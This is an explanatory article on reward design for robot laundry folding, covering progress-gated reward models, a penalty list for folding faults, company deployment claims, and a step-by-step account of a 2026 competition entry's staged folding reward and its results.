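If a clip's highest score against its own demonstration is 2.0, the robot's clip has to score at least 1.5 against that clip to pass the gate. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it has a match that passes the gate and its estimated progress is higher than at any earlier point in the attempt. Otherwise it earns 0, and the progress estimate does not change.

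Pengzhi Yang and colleagues compared the total reward for one failed fold and one successful fold. With the gate, the failed fold earned half as much as the successful one. Without the gate, it earned 1.89 times as much. Four other reward models, also adapted to reward only new highs, gave the failed fold between 82 and 97 per cent of the successful fold's reward. This comparison of a single pair of attempts illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

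Because only new highs count, the robot cannot earn more by folding and unfolding the same sleeve. But it also loses nothing if it ruins a half-finished shirt, whereas under potential-based shaping it would lose the reward it had earned. Each new high earns 1, whatever its size, so a robot that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 in ten small steps earns 10, while one that gets there in a single jump earns 1. In principle, this favours folding slowly enough to be rewarded at each point along the way.

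The folding test started with a flat orange shirt. A two-armed robot had to fold one side across, rotate the shirt by 45 degrees, and then fold another side across using only its left arm. An attempt succeeded only if the robot completed all three stages in order and the shirt ended up inside a target area on the table.

The team left the π0 policy itself unchanged and trained a small network to choose the random numbers from which π0 generates its movements. They trained this network with three different rewards and tested it after 30, 60 and 90 practice attempts. Before any of this training, the robot succeeded in 2 of 30 trials:

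| Reward | After 30 attempts | After 60 attempts | After 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Robometer | 4 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| RARM | 4 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

This is one of the few comparisons on real cloth in which only the reward changed. The success-only reward gave the robot little to learn from because complete three-stage folds were rare early in training. Robometer, the general reward model that gave the wrong drawer higher scores, did slightly better here. In another task, where one arm passed a container to the other, the robot succeeded in 5 of 30 trials with Robometer's reward, compared with 14 with the success-only reward. A dense reward can be worse than a success-only reward if its estimates of progress are unreliable.

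The difference between 25 and 9 successes is too large to be due to chance in the 30 test trials. It could still depend partly on variation between training runs, and the published table gives only one result for each reward and amount of practice. An operator recorded at the end of every attempt whether it had succeeded, but the success test covers only the order of the stages and the final position. Pengzhi Yang and colleagues note that ordinary colour images may not reveal subtle changes in an object's shape, which for a shirt would include shallow creases.

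### A list of folding faults

A person can also tell the robot about faults during the attempt. Rushuai Yang, Hecheng Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, trained a two-armed robot to take a T-shirt out of a basket, flatten it and fold it. Their reward has the same structure as the one in RECAP: −1 per step, 0 if the clothes are "neatly folded" and a large penalty for failure. What they added is a list of events that count as failures:

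| Event that brings the penalty | Rule that a person would take for granted |
|---|---|
| The gripper closes on nothing | Make sure you are holding the shirt |
| The gripper picks up several layers | Separate the layers first |
| The robot shakes the clothes repeatedly | If shaking hasn't worked, try something else |
| The robot starts folding before the garment is flat | Flatten first, then fold |
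| The robot hits the table | Keep your hands clear of the table |
| The robot flattens the garment again while folding | Don't undo the folds you have made |
| The attempt exceeds 10,000 steps, or about five and a half minutes | Don't take all day |

Nobody would state these rules when asking another adult to fold a shirt. The team presumably wrote several of them down after robots broke them.

Nearly all the rules concern how the robot should fold, which Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep out of the reward. The rule against re-flattening the shirt shows the risk. If the robot detects a bunched sleeve after its first fold, the best response may be to open the shirt and start over, but it would get a higher reward by continuing with the bad fold.

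The rules also need interpretation. Picking up several layers is a mistake when the robot is spreading out a shirt, but it is necessary for the second fold, because the first fold has already layered the fabric. The rule as written makes no exception for this. The list also doesn't specify how many shakes are too many or how flat is flat enough. In practice, a human operator watches the robot, stops it when something goes wrong and completes the task by remote control. The operator can apply the rules sensibly without anyone having to write out the exceptions.

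The list probably helps because it puts the penalty close to the mistake. The team used a discount factor of 0.99 and 30 steps per second, so a penalty that arrives 1,000 steps (about 33 seconds) after a mistake loses more than 99.99 per cent of its weight. If the only penalty came at the end of a five-minute attempt, it would have almost no weight at the moment the robot grasped the wrong layers.

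Every event on the list has the same penalty, equal to the average length of an attempt at the task. An empty grasp is therefore penalized as heavily as a collision with the table. A laundry operator would probably consider the collision worse, since it could damage the robot, while an empty grasp wastes only a second.

None of the rules defines "neatly". A shirt could avoid every penalty on the list and still have a creased front, a collar facing down or a size that doesn't match the rest of the pile. Whether it then earns 0 depends on who looks at it.

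The published results test the learning algorithm and not the list. RECAP's value model estimates how attempts turned out on average across all the recordings, including the ones that people rescued. It may therefore rate a tangled shirt too highly when the robot cannot yet untangle it. ALOE instead estimates what will happen if the current policy continues after a particular sequence of actions. These are the success rates for laundry:

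| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation, before any further training | 15.0% |
| Imitation with human corrections | 43.0% |
| Weighted imitation with a value model like RECAP's | 52.2% |
| ALOE | 58.7% |

Rushuai Yang and colleagues ran 60 trials per task. With that many trials, a success rate near 59 per cent has a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points, so ALOE's lead of 6.5 points over the next-best method could easily be chance. One of their tables gives the same standard error, but another gives 0.8 points, which is too small for 60 trials. They compared ALOE with RECAP itself only on packing phone accessories, where ALOE succeeded in 95 per cent of trials and RECAP in 70 per cent, so that comparison provides no evidence about folding.

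In another test, people disturbed the garment while the robot was folding it, and ALOE's success rate was 92.3 per cent. A robot is unlikely to fold better when people interfere, so the two tests probably counted success differently.

### Figures from robots at work

Companies have begun to publish figures from working laundries, and they use yet other measures. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published a post about partners that use its models, including Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. In the post, Weave describes the results in its own words, with videos from the live deployment.

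RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot at a business called Sea Breeze Cleaners worked autonomously 92 per cent of the time. The article attributes the figure to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, so this is a company's claim about its own product. In an eight-hour shift, the other 8 per cent comes to about 38 minutes, during which a person presumably helped the robot or controlled it. The figure measures time and not the quality of the folds, so a robot could work unaided all day and still produce creased shirts.

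The Weave robot ran π0.6, the model that Amin and colleagues used as a baseline without RECAP, so its 92 per cent is not a result for RECAP. It is also not comparable with the 97 per cent from the collar test, because the 92 per cent is a share of working time on customers' laundry and the 97 per cent is a share of attempts with a single shirt in a laboratory.

Gobano claims a success rate of 99.5 per cent, but only for towels, which have no collar, sleeves or front. If a worker folds 200 towels an hour, a robot at the claimed 68 per cent of that speed would attempt about 2,450 in an 18-hour shift and fail on about 12. Unless someone inspects every towel, the measured failure rate includes only the failures that someone happened to notice.

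A laundry could check such claims by counting how many robot-folded items its staff refold before delivery. The staff would apply the standard that customers already pay for, including its unwritten parts. To compare the robot with people, the laundry would also need to know how often staff refold items their colleagues folded.

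## A 2026 competition entry's folding reward, step by step

Competition results are easier to compare than company claims because the organizers test every robot the same way. Ilia Larchenko, an independent researcher, won the simulation round of a garment-folding competition in 2026. In *Learning to Fold*, he explains every term of the reward he trained with, including constants he chose by judgement and a mistake he noticed only after the competition.

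### The contest and its test

The LeHome Challenge 2026 was one of nine competitions that ICRA (2026), a large robotics conference, listed for its June meeting. In the first round, 62 teams submitted policies that folded garments in a simulator. The top eight then went to Vienna to fold real ones. The garments were long-sleeved tops, short-sleeved tops, long trousers and shorts. All were children's clothes because the robot arms have a limited reach, according to an early rules page (LeHome Challenge, 2025). Larchenko believed for two to three months that they were adult clothes, until he assembled a real robot for the final.

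The robot had two low-cost arms with six joints each. In simulation, the policy commanded all 12 joints 30 times a second, using images from one overhead camera and one camera on each wrist. Garments started flat on the table, so the robot didn't have to flatten them, but the policy had to identify the type of garment from the images.

The official test used keypoints, marked places on a garment such as the end of a sleeve. A simulator has their exact positions as part of its privileged state. Each condition required the distance between two keypoints to end up below a threshold or stay above one. Tops had five conditions, and trousers and shorts had four. A shirt that met four of its five conditions got the same failing result as a shirt the robot had never touched.

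Matas and colleagues added the second kind of condition to stop their robot from crumpling a towel, but it doesn't rule out all crumpling on a shirt. Hayes, whose team came 54th, shows a simulated shirt that the robot struggled to fold without crumpling, and the fold still passes the distance test. *LeHome* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the organizers' paper on their simulator, describes the task as folding a garment neatly, but none of the competition's conditions measures creases.

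### Half the reward for part of the fold

This test would be a sparse reward if used directly. Larchenko had already trained a policy to imitate demonstrations from the organizers, and it could complete some folds. To improve it, he built a staged reward from the official conditions, so he didn't need new keypoints or a new definition of success.

He first divides each distance by its threshold:

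d = distance between the two keypoints / threshold

A pair that should meet passes when d is 1 or less, and a pair that should stay apart passes when d is 1 or more. For example, if a cuff starts 48 cm from its target and has to come within 8 cm, d starts at 6 and has to fall to 1 or less. Using a ratio puts large and small garments on the same scale.

For tops and long trousers, the robot earns 0.5 for reaching an intermediate checkpoint, which Larchenko built from the same conditions. Meeting every condition brings the total to 1. Shorts were the easiest type, so they have no checkpoint, and the robot earns the whole reward when it succeeds.

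For tops, he also pays the first 0.5 gradually, as the main distance shrinks:

reward so far = 0.5 × (starting ratio − smallest ratio so far) / (starting ratio − ratio at the checkpoint)

The cuff's ratio might start at 6, with the checkpoint at 1. When the ratio has fallen to 3, the robot has closed 60 per cent of the gap and earned 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Because the formula uses the smallest ratio so far, the robot earns reward only for new progress, as with RARM. The formula also includes the ratio at the checkpoint, which is unknown until the robot gets there, but Larchenko calculates the rewards later, between rounds of training, from recordings.

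### Taking the reward back

A robot can reach the checkpoint with a shirt it is unlikely to finish folding, for example when the sleeve is in the right place but the rest of the shirt is bunched up. If the robot could keep the 0.5 in such cases, training would favour reaching the checkpoint over finishing the fold.

Larchenko's solution is to withdraw the whole reward if the attempt fails. He spreads the withdrawal evenly over the frames after the reward reached its highest total:

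reward per frame = −(total earned) / (T − t − 1)

T is the number of frames in the attempt, and t is the frame where the total peaked. The published formula lacks the minus sign. If a failed attempt lasts 900 frames (30 seconds) and the robot earned 0.5 by frame 400 and nothing after that, the withdrawal adds −0.5 / 499, or about −0.001, to the reward for each frame from 401 to the end.

Without discounting, every failure now has a return of 0 and every success a return of 1, as under the official test. A half-folded shirt brought a return of 19.5 when the designer gave 0.25 per step, but here it brings 0 if the robot holds it until time runs out. With Larchenko's discount factor of 0.999 per frame, the rewards and withdrawals don't quite cancel. If all 0.5 in this example arrived at frame 400, the robot would keep a return of about 0.11, because the later withdrawals count for less.

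Larchenko spread the withdrawal to avoid a sharp negative spike at the end. Spreading it also puts the penalty closer to the mistake. When he calculates the advantage of an action, each later reward counts for about 1.1 per cent less with every frame of delay. Counting only the rewards, the frame just after the peak gets about −0.09 from the spread withdrawal, whereas a single penalty of −0.5 in the last frame would have contributed only −0.002.

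Spreading the penalty evenly can penalize the wrong frames. If the robot ruined the shirt at frame 700, the 299 frames between the peak and the mistake carry the same penalty as the frames after it, whatever the robot did in them.

The withdrawal also makes the reward non-Markov. Two attempts can have the same state and action at frame 500, but one receives a penalty there because it fails 13 seconds later.

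### How a perfect prediction cancels the checkpoint

To calculate advantages, the training procedure needs an estimate of the reward still to come. The total is always 1 or 0, so the expected remaining reward is

V = P − R

where P is the probability that the attempt will succeed and R is the reward already earned. The same network that chooses the actions also predicts P from the camera images, so Larchenko did not need a separate value network.

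The usual estimate of how good a step was adds the reward for that step to the change in V. Larchenko noticed that the checkpoint reward then disappears. Say that folding a sleeve earns 0.3 and raises the predicted chance of success from 0.60 to 0.70. Before the fold, V is 0.60. After it, V is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The step therefore scores

0.30 + 0.40 − 0.60 = 0.10

which is just the rise in P. If the fold had earned 0.1 or 0.5, the score would still be 0.10. Any reward the robot receives now is a reward it can no longer receive later, so V falls by the same amount.

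If the predictions of P were perfect, nothing would be lost. The change in the chance of success would show exactly how much the action had helped, and a checkpoint could add no information. But the network's predictions are noisy, so the reward based on measured distances is still useful. Larchenko keeps part of it by using only half of V as the baseline:

| Strength of the baseline | Calculation for the same sleeve fold | Score |
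|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Full | 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.60 | 0.10 |

With the half-strength baseline, the score is half the reward plus half the change in P, ignoring discounting. The robot therefore gets credit for moving the sleeve even when the network doesn't detect the improvement, and also for improvements that the keypoints don't measure.

The best strength depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the prediction errors are independent of the true values, the strength that reduces random variation the most is

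α = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

α is 1 for a perfect predictor and close to 0 for a useless one. It is 0.5 when the errors vary as much as the true values do. Larchenko took the idea from online experiments, where statisticians use the same correction to reduce noise.

During the competition, he believed nobody could calculate α without knowing the true values, so he set it to 0.5 by judgement. He later realized that the recorded predictions and outcomes are enough to calculate it, provided the network made each prediction before it trained on that attempt. His later estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the garment type and the stage of training, with 0.5 close to the median. He now recommends recalculating α for each garment in every round.

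A partial baseline can also overstate the advantage of average actions in promising states. If half of all attempts from some state succeed and the robot has earned nothing yet, an average action from that state should have an advantage of 0. Under the half-strength baseline, it scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, if later rewards count in full. The policy may therefore train more on such actions, and Larchenko acknowledges that the advantage estimate is biased.

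### A second measure of progress

On the easiest garments, the success prediction soon passes 90 per cent and then barely changes, so it no longer distinguishes good actions from ordinary ones. It also drifts during training, because the chance of success from a given state changes as the policy improves.

Larchenko therefore added a second prediction, C, of how much of the task is complete. He trained it only on successful attempts, labelling each frame with the fraction of the attempt that had elapsed. Chen and colleagues showed that such labels conflict when some shirts take much longer to flatten than others. This is probably less of a problem here because every garment starts flat.

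The completion term uses 0.5C as a potential function, and at the end of the attempt he replaces C with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the term for each step is half the change in C. In this invented example, the network predicts 0 at the start, 0.4 after the first sleeve and 0.9 just before the end:

| Part of the attempt | If the fold succeeds | If the fold fails |
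|---|---|---|
| Start to first sleeve | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| First sleeve to nearly finished | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Final outcome | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0 |

All the intermediate predictions cancel, as in the proof by Ng and colleagues, and the sum is

0.5y − 0.5C₀

C₀ is the prediction for the first frame, which the robot can't influence. Over a whole attempt, the completion term therefore adds up to a constant plus half the outcome. The term breaks Grześ's rule that the potential should be zero wherever an episode ends, because a success ends with a potential of 0.5. This is harmless because it only increases the reward for success.

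The scores from the half-strength baseline add up in the same way, to y − 0.5P₀, where P₀ is the success prediction for the first frame. Together, the two parts come to

1.5y − 0.5P₀ − 0.5C₀

so the checkpoints and predictions affect only how the credit is divided among the actions within an attempt. The division matters because training treats each frame separately. With the weights Larchenko used, a change that comes two seconds after an action counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a change ten seconds later counts about 4 per cent as much.

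### From advantages to training data

Larchenko divides the advantages by their standard deviation and limits them to between −2 and 2. The probability of sampling a frame for training is proportional to eᴬ, where A is the frame's advantage after these two steps. A frame at the upper limit is therefore about 55 times as likely to be sampled as one at the lower limit. The policy also receives the advantage as an input, as in RECAP.

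Recordings become less useful as the policy improves, because their success predictions describe an older policy. Recomputing them with the newer network doesn't help, since its predictions become extreme on attempts it has already trained on. So as a recording ages, Larchenko gradually replaces the part of the advantage that depends on P with a comparison against average results for the same garment. The completion term stays, because a half-finished fold looks much the same whichever policy made it.

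For this comparison, he splits an attempt at the checkpoint. If a garment reaches the checkpoint in 80 per cent of attempts and ends up folded in 60 per cent, the average reward before the checkpoint is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so an attempt that gets there scores 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 for the first part. Of the attempts that reach the checkpoint, three quarters gain another 0.5 and one quarter lose the 0.5 they had, so the average change is 0.25. A success therefore scores +0.25 for the second part and a failure scores −0.75. The procedure then rescales these scores and spreads them over the frames, so an attempt that folds the first sleeve properly and ruins the second gets credit for the frames before the checkpoint and blame for those after it.

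### Near-misses and bare passes

An attempt ended as soon as the garment passed the test, but a nearly finished fold could stay on the table for many frames while the robot failed to complete it. Most recorded frames of nearly finished folds therefore came from failed attempts, and the network learned to predict failure from them.

The bias can be large. Suppose 60 attempts reach an almost finished fold. Fifty succeed after 10 more frames, and the other ten stay stuck for 200 frames each. The true chance of success is 50 in 60, or 83 per cent. But 2,000 of the 2,500 frames come from failures, so the network learns to predict 20 per cent. Its prediction would then drop just before a success, and the actions that finished the fold would lose credit.

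Larchenko corrected this in two places. When training the success prediction, he gave the last 20 frames of each successful attempt 20 times the normal weight. In the invented example, the 500 frames from successes would count as 10,000, and the prediction would rise to 83 per cent. This equals the actual success rate only because the near-misses in the example last 20 times as long as the successes. When calculating advantages, he replaced the last 30 predictions of each attempt with a straight line to the actual outcome. If the prediction was 0.4 one second before a success, it now rises by 0.02 per frame instead of dropping.

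The official test also counted a fold that barely passed the same as one that passed easily. Larchenko therefore ranked the successful attempts for each garment by the smallest margin by which the final fold met the conditions. The margin is 1 − d for a pair that should meet and d − 1 for a pair that should stay apart. For example, a shirt with margins of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 ranks below one with 0.2 for all five.

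Every frame from the tightest 20 per cent of successful folds got a bonus of 0.3 on its advantage. This made training about 35 per cent more likely to use those frames, unless they were already at the upper limit. The bonus is relative, so a fifth of the successes receive it whether the policy folds tightly or loosely. It also rewards only what the keypoints measure, so a shirt with excellent margins but a creased front can receive it, making the policy more likely to repeat that fold.

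The simulator offered another reward that reflected the "niceness" of the final fold, but Larchenko did not use it and doesn't explain why. The leaderboard counted only whether a fold passed the distance test, so making a passing fold nicer would not have improved his score.

### Success rates in simulation

For the official ranking, the organizers tested each policy on 20 garments of each type, with ten attempts per garment. The training demonstrations covered half of the garments. Larchenko's policy came first with an overall success rate of 79.63 per cent, which is 637 of 800 attempts. The second-placed team achieved 73.50 per cent, or 588. Zhu, in *fold clothes*, gives the official results for the team that included Hayes:

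| Garment type | Larchenko (1st) | Second place | Zhu and Hayes's team (54th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-sleeved tops | 74.5% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| Short-sleeved tops | 70.0% | 62.5% | 10.5% |
| Long trousers | 80.5% | 71.5% | 43.5% |
| Shorts | 93.5% | 87.0% | 66.5% |
| Overall | 79.63% | 73.50% | 40.00% |

All three did worst on short-sleeved tops. Larchenko attributes this to the tops' small sleeves and tight tolerances, and Zhu mentions small folds in the cloth, the direction of the sleeves and drifting grasps. The 54th-placed policy had learned only by imitating successful demonstrations. Hayes thinks reinforcement learning or corrections from an expert could have made it better at recovering from mistakes.

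The gap between first place and 54th is weak evidence about the reward, because the teams also used different networks, data and computing power. Results can also vary with the test set-up. Zhu's team had measured 55.2 per cent for its best model in its own trials, 15 points above its official score.

Even with this reward, Larchenko's policy usually failed after a serious mistake, because training favoured good actions it already produced and did little to make it try new ones. Some other failed folds looked almost correct but had one keypoint distance just outside its threshold. A customer might have accepted some of these and rejected the crumpled shirt that passed.

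### Second place with real garments

The rules changed for the final in Vienna, where a jury gave points for partial success, such as folding a single sleeve, and considered the quality of each step as well as the success rate. The LeHome Challenge's early rules page listed 5 points for a perfect step, 2.5 for a step with minor defects such as creases or misalignment, and 0 for an incomplete step. If the jury kept to that scale, a crease that went unpenalized in simulation would have halved the points for a step.

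Larchenko came second with 865 points out of a possible 1,080, behind a team with 895 that had been sixth in simulation. The team that had been second in simulation finished sixth with 470. The robot, cameras and garments changed along with the scoring, so the new order doesn't show that the simulation test had scored the wrong folds highly.

Larchenko dropped almost all of the reward system when he moved to a real robot. Nothing measured the keypoint distances there, and no automatic test labelled the outcomes, so he had no rewards from which to calculate advantages. He removed the advantage input and the keypoint-distance prediction, and stopped training the success prediction. He still trained the completion prediction, but no longer used it for a reward.

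He had little more than a week for this work. He took a late version of the simulation policy and trained it further by imitation. About 60 per cent of the training data came from the organizers' demonstrations on a real robot, 30 per cent from his own robot and 10 per cent from successful simulated folds. Li and colleagues also found that simulated data helps when real demonstrations are scarce. One of their policies folded a garment in 2 of 10 real trials after training on ten real demonstrations, and in 5 of 10 when they added simulated ones.

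Larchenko used his own interventions in place of an advantage. When the robot started to fail, he took over by remote control, corrected the garment and handed control back. Training used his corrections most often. It used the robot's actions less and less over the five seconds before each takeover, down to zero, because those actions had led to the failure. This method needs no keypoints or reward formula, but a person has to watch every attempt and decide when the fold is starting to go wrong. Larchenko calls it a crude replacement for a real advantage function, and believes that a learned reward on the real robot would almost certainly have helped.

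### Many changes and few ablations

Larchenko describes his report as "an engineering case study, not a controlled experiment". He built the system under competition pressure and did little formal ablation (removing one part at a time and retraining). His results therefore show that a policy trained with this reward can win, but not that the win depended on the withdrawal, the half-strength baseline, the completion term or the bonus for tight folds.

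Several other parts of the system could account for the 6.1-point lead. Larchenko changed the network and collected new attempts in about 140 sessions. Three times during the simulation round, he returned to an earlier version of the policy and continued training it on everything collected since. He also tuned how the finished policy ran, such as how many actions it carried out before observing the garment again.

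One of these settings shows how hard it is to guess which parts matter. The policy could generate two or three candidate movements and choose the one with the best predicted effect on success. The predictions barely correlated with the actual outcomes, yet attempts with several candidates consistently did better than attempts with one. Larchenko suspects the choice matters only at rare moments when the candidates differ greatly, but he did not test this.

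He estimates that a proper ablation study would have multiplied the time and money required. He thinks the final formula is over-engineered and that someone could probably simplify it without losing much.
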